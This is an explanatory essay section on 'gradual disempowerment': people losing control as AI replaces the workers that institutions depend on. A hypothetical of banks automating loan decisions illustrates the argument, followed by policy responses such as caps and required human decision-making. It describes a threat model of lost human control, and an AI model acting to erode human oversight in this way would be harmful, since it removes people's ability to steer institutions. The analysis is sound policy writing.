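### Decisions that people gradually stop making

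People could also lose control of their future without any AI system breaking a rule or attacking anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do what these people do, institutions will have less reason to serve them.

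Suppose 5,000 small banks each buy an AI system to advise on loans. At first an employee makes every decision, but some banks save money by letting the system decide alone, and offer cheaper loans. The others have to follow or lose customers. Ten years later, people make hardly any of the lending decisions. Each system is too weak to exceed the cap, and each belongs to a different bank, so a ban on central control doesn't apply either.

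Each bank's AI system may be aligned in the ordinary sense, because it does what the bank wants. The problem comes from the combined effect of thousands of decisions, each reasonable for the bank that made it. If the same thing happened in most industries, a government might collect most of its taxes from highly automated companies instead of from wages. A strike would then barely reduce its revenue, so it could ignore workers more easily. Those companies could also use their wealth to lobby for laws that favoured further automation, so workers' loss of economic influence would also reduce their political influence.

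A strict cap could slow this process by keeping AI from doing some jobs, and the ban would at least prevent one company from running all the banks' systems. But models already in use can do much office work. To keep people in charge, legislators would probably have to require that people make certain decisions, such as court judgments or large cuts to public services, and accept the extra cost. Those people would also need enough time and knowledge to disagree with the AI.
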